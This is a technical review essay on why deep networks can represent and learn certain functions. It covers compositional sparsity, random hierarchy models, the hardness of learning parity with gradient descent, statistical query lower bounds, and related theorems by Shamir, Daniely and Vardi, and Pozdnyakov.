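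Schwab and Mehta (2016) replied twelve days later in *Comment on “Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?”*. They agreed that preserving the free energy isn't enough and denied having claimed otherwise. Their mapping requires the stronger trace condition, that $\sum_h e^{T(v,h)}=1$ for every $v$. In the one-bit example these sums are 1.5 and 0.5. They average to 1, which preserves the free energy, but neither equals 1, so the example violates the condition. Schwab and Mehta also admitted that an equation in the 2014 paper wrongly presented the two requirements as equivalent, which may have caused the misunderstanding.

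Schwab and Mehta are right that the counterexample doesn't apply to a mapping that satisfies the trace condition. But the condition holds only if the Boltzmann machine reproduces the data distribution exactly, which they note in their 2014 paper is generally impossible. Chung and Kao (2020), in *Neural Monte Carlo Renormalization Group*, conclude that the mapping is therefore not a proper renormalization. They built a version that satisfies the condition for every setting of the weights. On a simulated two-dimensional magnet, its first step gave 1.000 for a quantity whose exact value is 1, while a standard rule gave 0.975. A Boltzmann machine can evidently be designed to carry out renormalization, but this doesn't show that deep learning does so on its own.

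Lin and Tegmark also have a conceptual objection. They see renormalization as a special case of distilling information about a chosen question. Unsupervised learning has no such question to determine what counts as noise, so they think renormalization has little to do with it. Mehta and Schwab accept that when the data are labeled, the task determines what is relevant.

Later papers still compare deep networks to renormalization but claim less. *Wilsonian Renormalization of Neural Network Gaussian Processes* (2024) notes that the early layer-by-layer comparisons had yet to predict how well a network does on new data. *Renormalization group for deep neural networks* (2025) finds that interactions in the field theories of neural networks are not local, which leaves one of the standard tools of renormalization ill-defined. Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees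 with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, still see renormalization as a useful source of questions about networks, but don't claim that networks are strictly renormalizable. This matters little for the cheap-learning argument, because its results about sufficient statistics and multiplication don't use renormalization.

### Representable does not mean learnable

Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick distinguish three questions about a network: which functions it can express, how many neurons and weights that takes, and how quickly it can learn good weights. They say they address only the first two, so their argument gives no condition on the data under which gradient descent works. At most it gives a necessary condition for success, because training can't find a good approximation that no network of that size can represent.

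Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick's example of data without usable patterns is encryption, which aims to produce output that looks random. Yet a cipher with a fixed key is a short chain of simple steps, and a modest network can represent the decryption function. The learner does not have the key, and a well-designed cipher leaves no practical way to work it out from examples. Training therefore fails, even though the data meet the requirements of a short description and a small network.

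No finite setting of the weights makes the multiplication gate with four softplus neurons exact, because the network's output grows at most in proportion to its inputs and a product grows faster. For the error to approach zero, the weights must therefore grow without limit, while the neurons' large outputs cancel more and more precisely. The Taylor expansion does not show that gradient descent would move the weights in this direction from a random start.

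Rolnick and Tegmark close with the same reservation, calling learning a complementary challenge and citing work showing that some simple functions take polynomial resources to compute but exponential resources to learn. A standard example is parity, the product of a chosen subset of inputs that are each $+1$ or $-1$. One hidden layer with about as many ReLU neurons as there are inputs can represent it, but when the inputs are uniformly random and the subset is large and unknown, gradient descent gets almost no information about which inputs belong to the subset.

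## Functions built from small parts

Tomaso Poggio of MIT and his colleagues have based a general theory of deep learning on compositional sparsity, the property that makes a tree of two-input gates much smaller than a single hidden layer.

Danhofer, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2025) call a function of $n$ inputs compositionally sparse if it is a composition of at most polynomially many (in $n$) constituent functions, each of which depends on at most a small constant number $c$ of variables. One can draw such a function as a graph without loops, with the inputs at the bottom, one constituent function at each node, and at most $c$ arrows leading into any node. The definition is meaningful only for a family of functions with growing $n$, since any single function satisfies some polynomial bound.

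Low polynomial degree, locality and dependence on few input coordinates are all special cases, as long as their bounds stay fixed while $n$ grows. None of them is necessary, as these compositionally sparse functions show:

| Function | Degree | Terms join only neighbouring inputs? | Inputs it depends on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $x_1x_2+x_2x_3+\dots+x_{n-1}x_n$ | 2 | yes | all |
| $x_1x_n$ | 2 | no | 2 |
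| $x_1x_2\cdots x_n$ | $n$ | no | all |

With real-valued inputs, the parts must also be reasonably smooth. Andrey Kolmogorov proved in 1957 that every continuous function of $n$ variables can be built from additions and about $2n^2$ continuous functions of one variable. So without a smoothness condition, every continuous function would be compositionally sparse. The one-variable functions in Kolmogorov's construction are generally too rough for the decomposition to help a network.

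### Counting the units

Poggio, Mhaskar and colleagues (2017), in *Why and When Can Deep*, measure smoothness by the number $m$ of continuous, bounded derivatives. If $m$ is all we know about a function of $n$ inputs, a network with one hidden layer needs on the order of $\varepsilon^{-n/m}$ units to guarantee an error of at most $\varepsilon$, and this rate is the best possible. Now suppose the function is a binary tree of two-input functions, such as

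$$f(x_1,\dots,x_4)=h_3\bigl(h_1(x_1,x_2),\,h_2(x_3,x_4)\bigr),$$

and each $h$ has $m$ bounded derivatives. A deep network with the same tree structure needs only on the order of $(n-1)\,\varepsilon^{-2/m}$ units. For $n=32$, $m=2$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, ignoring constants, the shallow network needs $0.1^{-16}=10^{16}$ units and the deep one needs $31\times10=310$.

The proof applies the shallow bound to each node, which has 2 inputs rather than $n$, and then limits how much errors can grow on the way up the tree. The theorem covers functions whose derivatives are small enough that an error never grows as it passes through a node, so the errors of the five levels at worst add up. Requiring an error of 0.02 at every node is therefore enough, which raises the total from 310 to 1,550.

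The $10^{16}$ is a bound for the worst smooth function, and most smooth functions are not trees of two-input functions, so a shallow network may need fewer units for a function that is. The sum of 32 numbers is such a tree, and a shallow network computes it easily. For some trees, though, a shallow network does need far more units than a deep one. Rolnick and Tegmark proved that a network with one hidden layer needs $2^{32}$, or about 4.3 billion, neurons to multiply 32 numbers.

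For a general graph, the number of units a deep network needs is a sum over nodes of $\varepsilon^{-d_v/m_v}$, where $d_v$ is the number of inputs to node $v$ and $m_v$ is its smoothness. One complicated node can dominate this sum. For example, a node with ten inputs and smoothness 2 adds about $10^5$ units at $\varepsilon=0.1$. The network's graph must contain the function's graph but may be larger.

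These results are all about what networks can represent. Poggio and colleagues also ran a small training experiment on CIFAR-10 with convolutional networks. In these networks, each unit takes input from a small patch of the layer below, and all patches share the same weights. Five-layer convolutional networks clearly outperformed fully connected ones, even when each patch had its own weights. This suggests that local wiring matters more than weight sharing, at least on images.

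### Is every useful function compositionally sparse?

In 2017, Poggio and colleagues had no firm explanation for why real problems should have this structure. They found the arguments from physics unsatisfactory and conjectured that the wiring of the human cortex is responsible, because it limits the questions people ask. They noted that their theorems don't support Lin and Tegmark's hierarchical argument, since the steps in a generating chain need not be functions with few inputs.

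Danhofer and colleagues offer a much more general reason. They reason that the functions people want to learn can be computed in polynomial time. Every such function is compositionally sparse, and deep networks can represent compositionally sparse functions with polynomially many parameters. They conclude that deep networks succeed because they exploit this structure.

There is a short proof that efficiently computable functions are compositionally sparse. A program that runs for $T$ steps can be unrolled into a Boolean circuit with on the order of $T\log T$ gates. A gate with $k$ inputs can be replaced by a tree of $k-1$ two-input gates, so an AND of 12 bits becomes 11 small ANDs. If $T$ is polynomial in $n$, the result is a graph of polynomially many two-input functions. *Efficient Turing Computability, Compositionally Sparse DAGs, and Neural Approximation* (Poggio, 2025) extends this to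 real-valued functions by fixing the number of bits for inputs and outputs, building the circuit for that precision and replacing each gate with a small subnetwork.

The theorem is true, but too general for us to learn much from it about any particular dataset. The converse nearly holds, because a computer can quickly evaluate any circuit of polynomial size. At finite precision, "compositionally sparse" therefore means little more than "efficiently computable". The circuit may also be very deep. A program that runs for a million steps gives a circuit with on the order of 20 million gates, possibly in a million layers.

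A function built from small parts can still be hard to learn. In 1986, Oded Goldreich, Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali showed how to build pseudorandom functions from any one-way function, which is easy to compute but hard to invert. A secret key selects one function from a family, and without the key no efficient algorithm can distinguish that function's outputs from random bits. A learner that predicted the labels of new inputs better than chance could make that distinction, so no efficient learner exists, whether it uses gradient descent or another method. Yet anyone with the key can compute the function quickly, so it is compositionally sparse and a deep network of polynomial size can represent it.

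So if one-way functions exist, as most of cryptography assumes, compositional sparsity can't be sufficient for learning. Danhofer and colleagues cite this result and accept the conclusion. Poggio writes that efficient optimization also follows from compositional sparsity, through a hierarchical search over the graph. He gives no theorem for this, and as a general claim about learning from examples it contradicts the 1986 result.

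Learning becomes much easier if the examples include intermediate results. For a parity over an unknown subset of 30 inputs, each example could also list the running product of the subset's coordinates after every input. When an input equals $-1$, the running product changes sign if and only if that input is in the subset. Ten random examples are then enough to identify the whole subset with 97% probability. Danhofer and colleagues conjecture that chain-of-thought, in which a language model writes out its reasoning step by step, helps for this reason.

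Nobody has characterised which graphs a learner can discover from input-output pairs alone, or how much intermediate supervision it needs to keep training from becoming exponentially hard. There is evidence that SGD can find which inputs matter at the first layer, but whether it finds the right parts at later layers is unknown. A function also has many decompositions, and it is unclear which one a network would learn.

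### The random hierarchy model

To measure how many examples a hierarchical task takes, one needs data with a known hierarchy. Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues (2023), in *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data*, built a synthetic family, the random hierarchy model. It works like a grammar:

- Start with one of $n_c$ class labels.
- Replace the label with a string of $s$ symbols, picking one of its $m$ allowed strings at random.
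- Replace each of those symbols in the same way with $s$ symbols from the next vocabulary down, and repeat until there have been $L$ rounds of replacement.

The input is the final string of $d=s^L$ symbols, and the task is to recover the label. Each vocabulary has $v$ symbols. The rules are chosen at random once and then fixed, and no string has two parents. The $m$ strings that share a parent are called synonyms, because swapping one for another never changes the label. So the target is a tree of functions with $s$ inputs each.

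Convolutional networks slightly deeper than the hierarchy learned the task from about $n_cm^L$ examples. With $n_c=m=v=8$, $s=2$ and $L=3$, that is 4,096 examples out of about 16.8 million possible inputs. Since $m^L=d^{\ln m/\ln s}$, the number is polynomial in the input length $d$, and here it grows as $d^3$. Fully connected networks with one hidden layer needed a fixed fraction of all possible inputs, which is exponential in $d$. Deep networks in the lazy regime, where the weights barely move, also needed exponentially many examples, even when their architecture matched the tree.

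The formula $n_cm^L$ comes from comparing a signal with sampling noise. Synonyms occur equally often in each class, so a learner can find them by counting. From a given class, the rules can unfold in $m^L$ ways at a given position and produce $mv$ possible strings, which gives $m^L/(mv)$ ways per string. The signal is the relative difference between a string's true frequency in a class and the average. Because the rules are random, this difference is about $(m^L/(mv))^{-1/2}$. Among $P$ training examples, about $P/(n_cmv)$ have that class and that string, so the sampling noise is about $(P/(n_cmv))^{-1/2}$. The signal exceeds the noise once $P$ passes $n_cm^L$. In a simplified network with this much data, a single gradient step gives synonyms nearly the same internal representation.

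### The same tree without correlations

This explanation predicts that a hierarchy without such correlations should be hard to learn. Suppose each ordered pair of the symbols $a,b,c$ determines one of three labels. If $aa$ and $ab$ have label 1 and $ac$ has label 2, the first symbol is correlated with the label, since seeing $a$ first raises the probability of label 1 from 1/3 to 2/3. The correlation disappears if the symbols instead stand for 0, 1 and 2 and the label is their sum modulo 3, because knowing only the first symbol then doesn't change the probability of any label.

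Cagnetta and colleagues built a version of the model in which every string at every level is equally common in all classes. Parity is the special case $m=v=n_c=2$. Deep convolutional networks whose structure matched the tree did barely better than guessing, even after training on more than 90% of all possible inputs, particularly when $v>2$.

This is the most informative experiment in this section because its two versions differ only in the rules inside the nodes. Both use the same input distribution, in which every string is equally likely, and the same network, number of parts and part size. The rules therefore decide whether the target is learned.

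Ren, Dandi and colleagues (2026) prove in *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining* that, in the case with correlations, a deep convolutional network learns the model from about $m^L$ examples, up to smaller factors, in polynomially many gradient steps. Their proof requires every allowed string to be reasonably common. It also requires any two strings that aren't synonyms to give label probabilities that differ by at least about $m^{-l/2}$, where $l$ is the number of levels up to the label. Random rules satisfy this with high probability in the regime they check, but the uncorrelated version violates it because the difference there is zero.

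The training in the theorem is quite unlike ordinary training. The network's patches match the tree from the start, and gradient descent trains one layer at a time from the input upward. Each layer learns to predict the label from a single patch of its input through a fixed random nonlinearity, which is a convex problem. So the theorem shows that the correlations are enough for some gradient method to succeed, but it doesn't explain why training all the layers at once also works.

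### Changing what the network predicts

The number of examples needed also depends on the training objective. *Learn from your own latents and not from tokens* (Korchinski, Favero and Wyart, 2026) compares ways to learn the same hierarchy without labels. If the network predicts hidden symbols of the input, as language models do, it needs about $vm^{L+1}$ examples, because each rule between a string and what it helps predict multiplies the number needed by $m$. If it first works out the symbols one level up and then predicts those from each other, there are only three such rules at every level, so about $vm^3$ examples are enough whatever the depth. For $v=m=8$ and $L=5$, that is about 4,100 examples instead of 2.1 million.

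They prove the $vm^3$ bound, up to logarithmic factors, for a clustering algorithm, and measure exponents of $3.1\pm0.3$ for that algorithm and about 2.9 for a neural network trained end to end. The bound breaks down when every string is allowed at every level, because all inputs are then equally likely and nothing can be learned from them without labels. This method therefore relies on structure in the input distribution, while the supervised experiments above succeed without it.

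Writing down intermediate results can help too. In *A Hierarchical Language Model with Predictable Scaling Laws*, Gaitonde, Koehler and colleagues (2026) generated text by giving each node of a tree a random colour different from its parent's and reading off the bottom row. When each node has enough children relative to the number of colours, a model that looks back over only a small part of the text almost always produces text that no colouring of the tree allows. A model with a working memory of about $\log n$ bits can generate sequences of length $n$ exactly, and the transformers they trained behaved as predicted. The result only partly supports the conjecture about chain-of-thought, because the failure comes from lost information rather than a hard search.

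### Do real data look like this?

The evidence is indirect. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* uses the same kind of grammar to predict a phase transition, an abrupt change partway through generation in diffusion models, and reports finding it in both images and text. The finding is consistent with hierarchical data, but it doesn't measure the correlations between parts and labels that supervised learning depends on.

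Cagnetta and colleagues also applied their formula to CIFAR-10. With 10 classes, three levels and between 5 and 15 synonyms, $n_cm^L$ gives roughly 1,000 to 30,000 examples, comparable to what modern networks need. However, they chose reasonable values for the number of levels and synonyms and didn't measure them. With four levels, the formula gives 6,000 to 500,000 examples, and CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images.

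## Why a good input distribution or a simple target is not enough alone

The hierarchical task that deep networks failed to learn had the same inputs, tree and network as one they did learn, so good inputs were not enough. The simplest case of the failed task is parity, where one can work out exactly what goes wrong. Its inputs and target both look easy, because the inputs are independent fair coin flips with the same spread in every direction and a small network can compute the target.

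### Parity leaves almost no trace in the gradient

Let $x$ have $d$ coordinates, each $+1$ or $-1$, and let $p_S(x)=\prod_{i\in S}x_i$ be the parity over a subset $S$. The product depends only on the sum $s$ of the coordinates in $S$, since $s$ determines how many of them are $-1$. With two coordinates, $s$ is $-2$, $0$ or $2$, and

$$[s+3]_+-2[s+2]_++2[s]_+$$

equals $1$, $-1$ and $1$, where $[z]_+$ is the ReLU function. In general $|S|+1$ ReLU units are enough, and Shoshani and Shamir (2025), in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*, show that the weights can stay modest.

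The number of examples isn't the obstacle either. If the inputs are written as bits, a parity is the sum modulo 2 of the coordinates in $S$, so each example gives one linear equation for which coordinates are in $S$. With 30 input coordinates, 40 random examples determine $S$ with probability above 99.9%, and Gaussian elimination solves the equations quickly.

The trouble is in the gradient. Suppose a network $f(x;w)$ trains on the loss $F_S(w)=\frac12\mathbb{E}[(f(x;w)-p_S(x))^2]$, averaged over all inputs. Writing $g_j$ for the derivative of the network's output with respect to weight $w_j$,

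$$\frac{\partial F_S}{\partial w_j}=\mathbb{E}[f\,g_j]-\mathbb{E}[p_S\,g_j].$$

Only the last term depends on $S$. The product of two different parities is the parity over the coordinates that belong to exactly one of the two subsets, and its average is zero. The $2^d$ parities are therefore orthonormal functions, and the squared correlations of any function with a set of orthonormal functions cannot add up to more than its own mean square:

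$$\sum_S \mathbb{E}[p_S\,g_j]^2\le\mathbb{E}[g_j^2].$$

Averaging over all subsets and adding up the weights gives the bound in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah, 2017). For a random $S$, the part of the gradient that depends on $S$ has an expected squared size of at most $G^2/2^d$, where $G^2$ is the mean squared size of the gradient of the network's output.

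For $d=30$, the typical size of this signal is at most $G/32{,}768$. Early in training, a batch of $B$ examples estimates the gradient with an error of about $G/\sqrt B$, so the signal stands out only when $B$ reaches about a billion, the number of possible inputs. Training therefore follows nearly the same path whatever $S$ is. The bound holds for any weights and any architecture, so a wider or deeper network doesn't help unless it makes $G$ exponentially large. The bound also holds for common classification losses.

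An experiment in the same paper supports this. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues chose a random subset and trained one hidden layer of $10d$ ReLU units, several times more than the task requires, with the hinge loss (a standard classification loss). The accuracy after a fixed number of steps fell as $d$ grew. Around $d=30$, the network did no better than guessing after a reasonable training time.

They also replaced the coordinates with pictures. Each input was a tuple of $k$ images of $28\times28$ pixels, each showing one straight line, and the label was the product of $k$ signs, one for whether each line sloped up or down. With only this final label, training slowed as $k$ grew, until 20,000 steps brought no progress. Adding each image's own sign to the loss made training much faster, and they ran that version for only 2,500 steps. The inputs and the network were the same in both cases, so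 the improvement came from the added information about the intermediate results.

Parity is an extreme case because a learner gains nothing from finding only some of the coordinates in $S$. Even the product of all but one of them is uncorrelated with the label, so the learner must find them all at once. Leap complexity measures this difficulty for general targets. The lack of correlation depends on each coordinate being equally likely to be $1$ or $-1$. If the coordinates are biased, the label also correlates with single coordinates.

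### Learners that see only averages

Michael Kearns generalised this argument in 1998 with the statistical query model. A statistical query method submits a function $\phi(x,y)$ with values between $-1$ and $1$ and a tolerance $\tau$, and receives some number within $\tau$ of the average $\mathbb{E}[\phi(x,y)]$, with no access to individual examples. The gradient of an average loss is a list of such averages, so gradient descent with limited precision fits the model. A tolerance of $0.001$ is roughly the accuracy of an average over a million examples.

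Kiani, Wang and Weber (2024), in *Hardness of Learning Neural Networks under the Manifold Hypothesis*, give a short version of the lower bound. Suppose the reply to each query is the average of its true answer over all $2^d$ parities. For nearly every pair of inputs, a random parity assigns labels that behave like two independent coin flips, so the true answer varies little from one parity to another, with a variance of at most about $6/2^d$. The reply is therefore within the tolerance $\tau$ of the true answer for all but a fraction of at most about $6/(\tau^2 2^d)$ of the parities, and each query can eliminate only that fraction. For $d=100$ and $\tau=0.001$, this is about 5 in $10^{24}$. A learner therefore needs on the order of $\tau^2 2^d$ queries.

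A correlational statistical query method can use only averages of the form $\mathbb{E}[y\,\phi(x)]$. Gradient descent on the squared error is such a method if the input distribution is known, because the label enters the gradient only through $\mathbb{E}[y\,g_j]$. For labels of $\pm1$, the restriction loses nothing, since any $\phi(x,y)$ can then be written as $a(x) + y\,b(x)$. For real-valued labels, it can lose a great deal. A general statistical query method can also use averages such as $\mathbb{E}[y^2\phi(x)]$, which may reveal structure that no correlation with $y$ does.

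Shoshani and Shamir point out two gaps in the model. It allows the errors in the replies to be as unhelpful as possible, but the errors in real training are random. It also covers only an unknown parity, but ordinary networks also fail on a fixed parity, such as the product of all the coordinates. A fixed function cannot be hard for every learner, because a learner could ignore the data and output that function. A theorem about a fixed parity therefore has to specify the network and the training method.

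Shoshani and Shamir analyze a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units and Gaussian starting weights, trained by gradient descent with Gaussian noise added at each step. Their loss is $-\mathbb{E}[f(x)p_S(x)]$, which is $0$ for a network that always outputs zero and $-1$ for a perfect one. Unless the width, the number of steps or some other parameter is exponentially large in $|S|$, the final loss is within $e^{-|S|/18}$ of zero with high probability. Training fails because whether a unit with random weights is on or off has almost no correlation with the parity, with a mean square correlation below $6e^{-|S|/4}$. If the weights were all equal, the correlation could be as large as about $|S|^{-1/2}$, so the failure depends on the starting weights as well as the data.

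The constants in this theorem are large. With noise of standard deviation 1, 2,000 inputs, 2,000 hidden units and 1,000 steps, the theorem applies only when $S$ has about 1,700 coordinates. In experiments, training already fails with 30 inputs. The choice of network also matters. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues note that an LSTM, a network that reads its input one entry at a time, can solve the parity over all coordinates.

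### Shamir's two theorems

One could object that coin flips are unnatural inputs and parities unnatural targets. In *Distribution-Specific Hardness of Learning Neural Networks*, Shamir (2016) therefore asked whether a natural input distribution could guarantee success for any target, or a natural target could guarantee it for any input distribution.

**Simple targets on arbitrary inputs.** The targets are small networks that add up ReLU units and clip the result to lie between 0 and 1:

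$$h(x)=\min\Bigl(1,\ \sum_i[w_i\cdot x]_+\Bigr).$$

Shamir proves that for each target network in a certain class, every polynomial-time, linearly invariant learner fails on some input distribution. The target's weight vectors must be linearly independent and of moderate length, and its number of units must grow with $d$, however slowly.

A learner is linearly invariant if multiplying all the inputs by an invertible matrix leaves its predictions unchanged. Ordinary gradient descent is invariant to rotations, because the gradient for each first-layer weight vector is a multiple of the input. Whitening the data first makes it invariant to every invertible matrix. Shamir regards batch normalization and Adagrad, two common training techniques, as approximate forms of whitening.

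The proof uses a change of coordinates. Suppose the label depends on $x_1+x_2$. With the new inputs $z=(x_1+x_2,\,x_2)$, the labels depend on $z_1$ alone, and a linearly invariant learner makes the same predictions for both versions of the data. If it can learn the target that depends on $z_1$ under every input distribution, it can also learn the one that depends on $x_1+x_2$ under every input distribution. The same argument applied to whole networks shows that a learner that can learn one target under all distributions can learn all targets under all distributions.

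Such a learner would contradict the assumption that no efficient algorithm can certify that a random K-SAT formula has no solution. These formulas are long lists of random constraints on yes-or-no variables, with $K$ variables in each constraint. Shamir's theorem depends on this assumption, and the bad input distribution may be quite artificial. The theorem doesn't cover gradient descent on unwhitened inputs, nor does it apply to a target with a single linear unit.

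**Good inputs with a periodic target.** The inputs come from a Gaussian, a mixture of Gaussians, or another sufficiently smooth distribution. The target is $\psi(w^\star\!\cdot x)$, where $\psi$ has period 1 and $w^\star$ has a random direction and length $2r$. If $\psi$ is a triangle wave, a ReLU network with one hidden layer can compute the target on any bounded range.

Shamir shows that for any network with fixed weights, the gradient is almost the same for every direction of $w^\star$. For Gaussian inputs, its variance across directions is at most about $e^{-c\min(d,r^2)}$ for some constant $c$, up to a factor for the size of the network's own gradient. This is the parity argument with an unknown direction in place of an unknown subset. It assumes that the learner gets gradients with a small error, but it needs no assumption from complexity theory. If the error is about the cube root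 of the variance bound, then with high probability the learner's output does not depend on $w^\star$ unless the learner takes exponentially many steps.

A cosine makes the landscape explicit. Take $x$ to be standard Gaussian, the target $\cos(2\pi w^\star\!\cdot x)$ and the model $\cos(2\pi w\cdot x)$. When $w^\star$ is not very short, the mean squared error is almost exactly

$$1+\tfrac12e^{-8\pi^2\|w\|^2}-e^{-2\pi^2\|w-w^\star\|^2}-e^{-2\pi^2\|w+w^\star\|^2}.$$

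The only stationary points are a maximum at $w=0$ and two minima with zero error, at $w^\star$ and $-w^\star$. The error rises to 0.71 at a distance of $0.25$ from $w^\star$ and to 0.993 at a distance of $0.5$. At a distance of 1, it differs from its plateau value of 1 by about three billionths, and the gradient has a size of about $10^{-7}$. For the two-dimensional example with $w^\star=(2,2)$, a batch would need on the order of $10^{16}$ examples to distinguish that gradient from sampling noise.

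In 30 dimensions, a starting point with the right length but a random direction is within $0.5$ of either minimum less than once in $10^{20}$ tries. Gradient descent fails here even though the loss has no bad local minima. In the six-point example of Świrszcz and colleagues, gradient descent stops because no nearby setting is better, whereas here a better setting exists in a direction that the gradient does not indicate. Showing that a loss has no bad minima therefore does not show that training succeeds.

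Shamir concludes that explaining the success of neural networks requires "a careful combination of assumptions" on the inputs and the target together. The theorems support this for broad conditions, such as smooth inputs or a target that is a small network. They don't rule out that a much stricter condition on the inputs or the target alone is enough. For example, a linear target is learnable under any input distribution, and a learner can memorise any target if the inputs take only a few values.

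### Inputs on a low-dimensional surface

The manifold hypothesis, a popular condition on the inputs, holds that high-dimensional data lie on or near a smooth surface, or manifold, of much lower dimension. The dimension of the surface is its intrinsic dimension, and the number of input coordinates is the ambient dimension. Kiani and colleagues found that a low intrinsic dimension and a limit on curvature are not enough to make neural networks learnable.

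Curvature is measured here by the surface's reach, the largest distance such that every point closer than that to the surface has a single nearest point on it. A circle of radius $R$ has reach $R$, and a surface that bends sharply or nearly touches itself has a small reach.

The counterexample is a one-dimensional curve that winds through the cube $[0,1]^n$, past many of its corners. It follows a Gray code, a list of all $k$-bit strings in which neighbours differ in one bit. For three bits the order is 000, 001, 011, 010, 110, 111, 101, 100. To keep the turns gentle, the construction repeats each bit about $4R^2$ times, so a curve in $n$ dimensions with reach $R$ passes about $2^{n/(4R^2)}$ corners. For $n=100$, that is $2^{100}$ corners if $R=0.5$, about 34 million if $R=1$, and 64 if $R=2$ (after rounding down to whole bits).

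The label is a parity over an unknown subset of the first half of the code's bits. Those bits change rarely along the curve, so they are exactly 0 or 1 at almost every point, and their values at a random point are nearly uniform. The learner therefore faces parity on uniform inputs again, although the data have intrinsic dimension one. If the curve's reach grows more slowly than $\sqrt n$, any statistical query method needs exponentially many queries to learn networks with one hidden layer on such curves. Under a cryptographic assumption, a similar result holds for every efficient algorithm.

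The curve is hard because it is exponentially long. Kiani and colleagues restore learnability by requiring that polynomially many random samples cover the surface, so that almost every new input has a sample very close by. A target network of fixed depth with polynomially bounded weights can't change much over such a short distance, so the learner can copy the label of the nearest sample. For a fixed intrinsic dimension, any of these conditions is sufficient:

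- The volume of the surface grows only polynomially with $n$, and the data are spread fairly evenly over it. A reach that grows faster than $\sqrt n$ guarantees the bound on volume.
- The Ricci curvature, which controls how fast volume grows with distance, has a positive lower bound, as on a sphere of fixed radius.
- The Ricci curvature has any fixed lower bound, and the surface fits in a ball whose radius grows at most like $\log n$.

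Apart from mild limits on the target, these conditions concern only the inputs, and they are sufficient for learning. However, the proof uses a learner other than gradient descent, and the number of samples it needs grows exponentially with the intrinsic dimension. For example, covering a ten-dimensional surface at a spacing of $0.1$ takes around $10^{10}$ samples.

Gradient-based training did much better in the experiments than the covering argument guarantees. A network with 100 hidden units, trained on 1,000 examples from a sphere in a ten-dimensional subspace, reached low test error at every ambient dimension tested, even though the targets came from a class that is hard to learn with Gaussian inputs. On the winding curve with reach $0.5$, a larger network trained on fresh examples at every step succeeded only when the ambient dimension was small, and using three hidden layers did not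 help. The covering argument predicts which of the two cases is learnable, but it doesn't explain why 1,000 examples were enough for the sphere.

It explains even less about real images. Kiani and colleagues estimated intrinsic dimensions with diffusion models, which learn to remove noise from images and so indicate the directions back to the surface. For images of 784 pixels, the estimates ranged from 66 to 120 for the ten classes of handwritten digits, from 128 to 205 for Japanese characters and from 125 to 596 for items of clothing. No dataset could cover surfaces with so many dimensions. Kiani and colleagues suggest that real data are in an intermediate regime, where neither their hardness result nor their guarantee applies.

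### Gaussian inputs and two hidden layers

Gaussian elimination learns parities easily, so parity shows a weakness of gradient methods, not of learners in general. By contrast, *From Local Pseudorandom Generators to Hardness of Learning* (Daniely and Vardi, 2021) proves that no efficient algorithm, including SGD, can learn ReLU networks of depth three (two hidden layers and an output unit) on standard Gaussian inputs, even when the number of hidden units is an arbitrarily small power of the input dimension.

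The result assumes that local pseudorandom generators exist. Such a generator turns $n$ secret random bits into a much longer string of $n^s$ bits. A public random list specifies which $k$ secret bits go into each output bit, and a fixed rule combines them. One candidate rule adds a few of the bits to the majority vote of the others, modulo 2. The assumption is that for every $s$, some fixed $k$ and some rule give an output that no efficient algorithm can reliably distinguish from coin flips.

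The proof turns the generator into a learning problem:

1. Each output bit becomes an example. The input encodes which secret bits went into it, and the label is the output bit itself.
2. A small network with the secret bits stored in its weights computes all these labels, so the target is representable.
3. As with the pseudorandom functions of 1986, an efficient learner could then distinguish the generator from coin flips, which contradicts the assumption.

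Daniely and Vardi generate examples whose inputs follow the Gaussian distribution exactly, and a large enough share of these inputs encode a choice of secret bits. Their result goes further than the 1986 one because the inputs and the depth of the network are as benign as in many theorems about successful training. Unlike the bounds for parities and periodic functions, it still depends on an unproven assumption.

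### A hard function that nobody designed to be hard

Parities, periodic functions and pseudorandom generators all come from families with a hidden choice, but the Möbius function $\mu(n)$ from number theory is a single fixed function. It is 0 if a square larger than 1 divides $n$, and otherwise it is $+1$ or $-1$ depending on whether $n$ has an even or odd number of prime factors. So $\mu(6)=1$, $\mu(30)=-1$ and $\mu(12)=0$. Mathematicians have long believed that its signs behave like coin flips.

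*On (Not) Learning the Möbius Function* (Pozdnyakov, 2026) proves that fully connected networks of any depth and width fail to learn the Möbius function of $n$ from either the remainders of $n$ after division by $d$ different primes or the $d$ digits of $n$ in a prime base, with each remainder or digit encoded as a point on a circle. The proof assumes training by noisy gradient descent from a Gaussian start, with the number of steps and the precision of the gradients growing at most polynomially in $d$. The probability that the trained network beats the constant answer zero by even $d^{-c}$ in mean squared error falls faster than any power of $1/d$. Kernel methods and correlational statistical query methods with the same symmetry also fail.

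The proof handles a fixed target with a symmetry argument similar to Shamir's. Rotating the circles doesn't change how the training method works, so learning $\mu$ is as hard as learning a randomly rotated copy of it. Training could then succeed only if $\mu$ correlated with some simple wave on the encoded inputs. Harold Davenport proved in 1937 that $\mu$ has no such correlation of useful size when the inputs are encoded as remainders. Pozdnyakov extends later results for binary digits to every prime base and notes that the generalized Riemann hypothesis would give stronger bounds.

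For digits, the proven failure probability has the form $e^{-Ad^{1/10}}$. Since $d^{1/10}$ is only about 2 for a number with 1,000 digits, the theorem is about extremely long inputs. David Lowry-Duda's experiments on transformers show the same pattern at ordinary sizes. Given remainders, the transformers learned to predict whether $\mu(n)$ is zero better than chance, but struggled to beat guessing on $\mu(n)$ itself. Parity is an easy clue for the first task, since about 81% of odd numbers but only 41% of even ones have no square factor and so a nonzero $\mu(n)$.

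The Möbius result is weaker evidence about simple targets than parity is. The Möbius function is simple to define, but nobody knows a fast way to compute it without factoring $n$, so a network of feasible size may not be able to represent it. The result also depends on the encoding and the symmetry. The theorem does not cover a transformer with learned embeddings and ordinary SGD, though Pozdnyakov expects that to fail as well. A closely related function, which is $+1$ when 2 divides $n$ an even number of times and $-1$ when it divides $n$ an odd number of times, is easy to predict. The last binary digit alone gives the correct sign 83% of the time.

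### Networks that escape the lower bounds

In *Provable limitations of deep learning* (2018), Emmanuel Abbe and Colin Sandon prove that training fails on parities when it keeps only limited memory of each sample or includes enough randomness. For full gradient descent, exponentially small Gaussian noise is enough. They also argue that lower bounds for gradient methods need restrictions such as noise or limited precision, because averages over many examples hide a parity, but the exact gradient on a single example can reveal that example completely.

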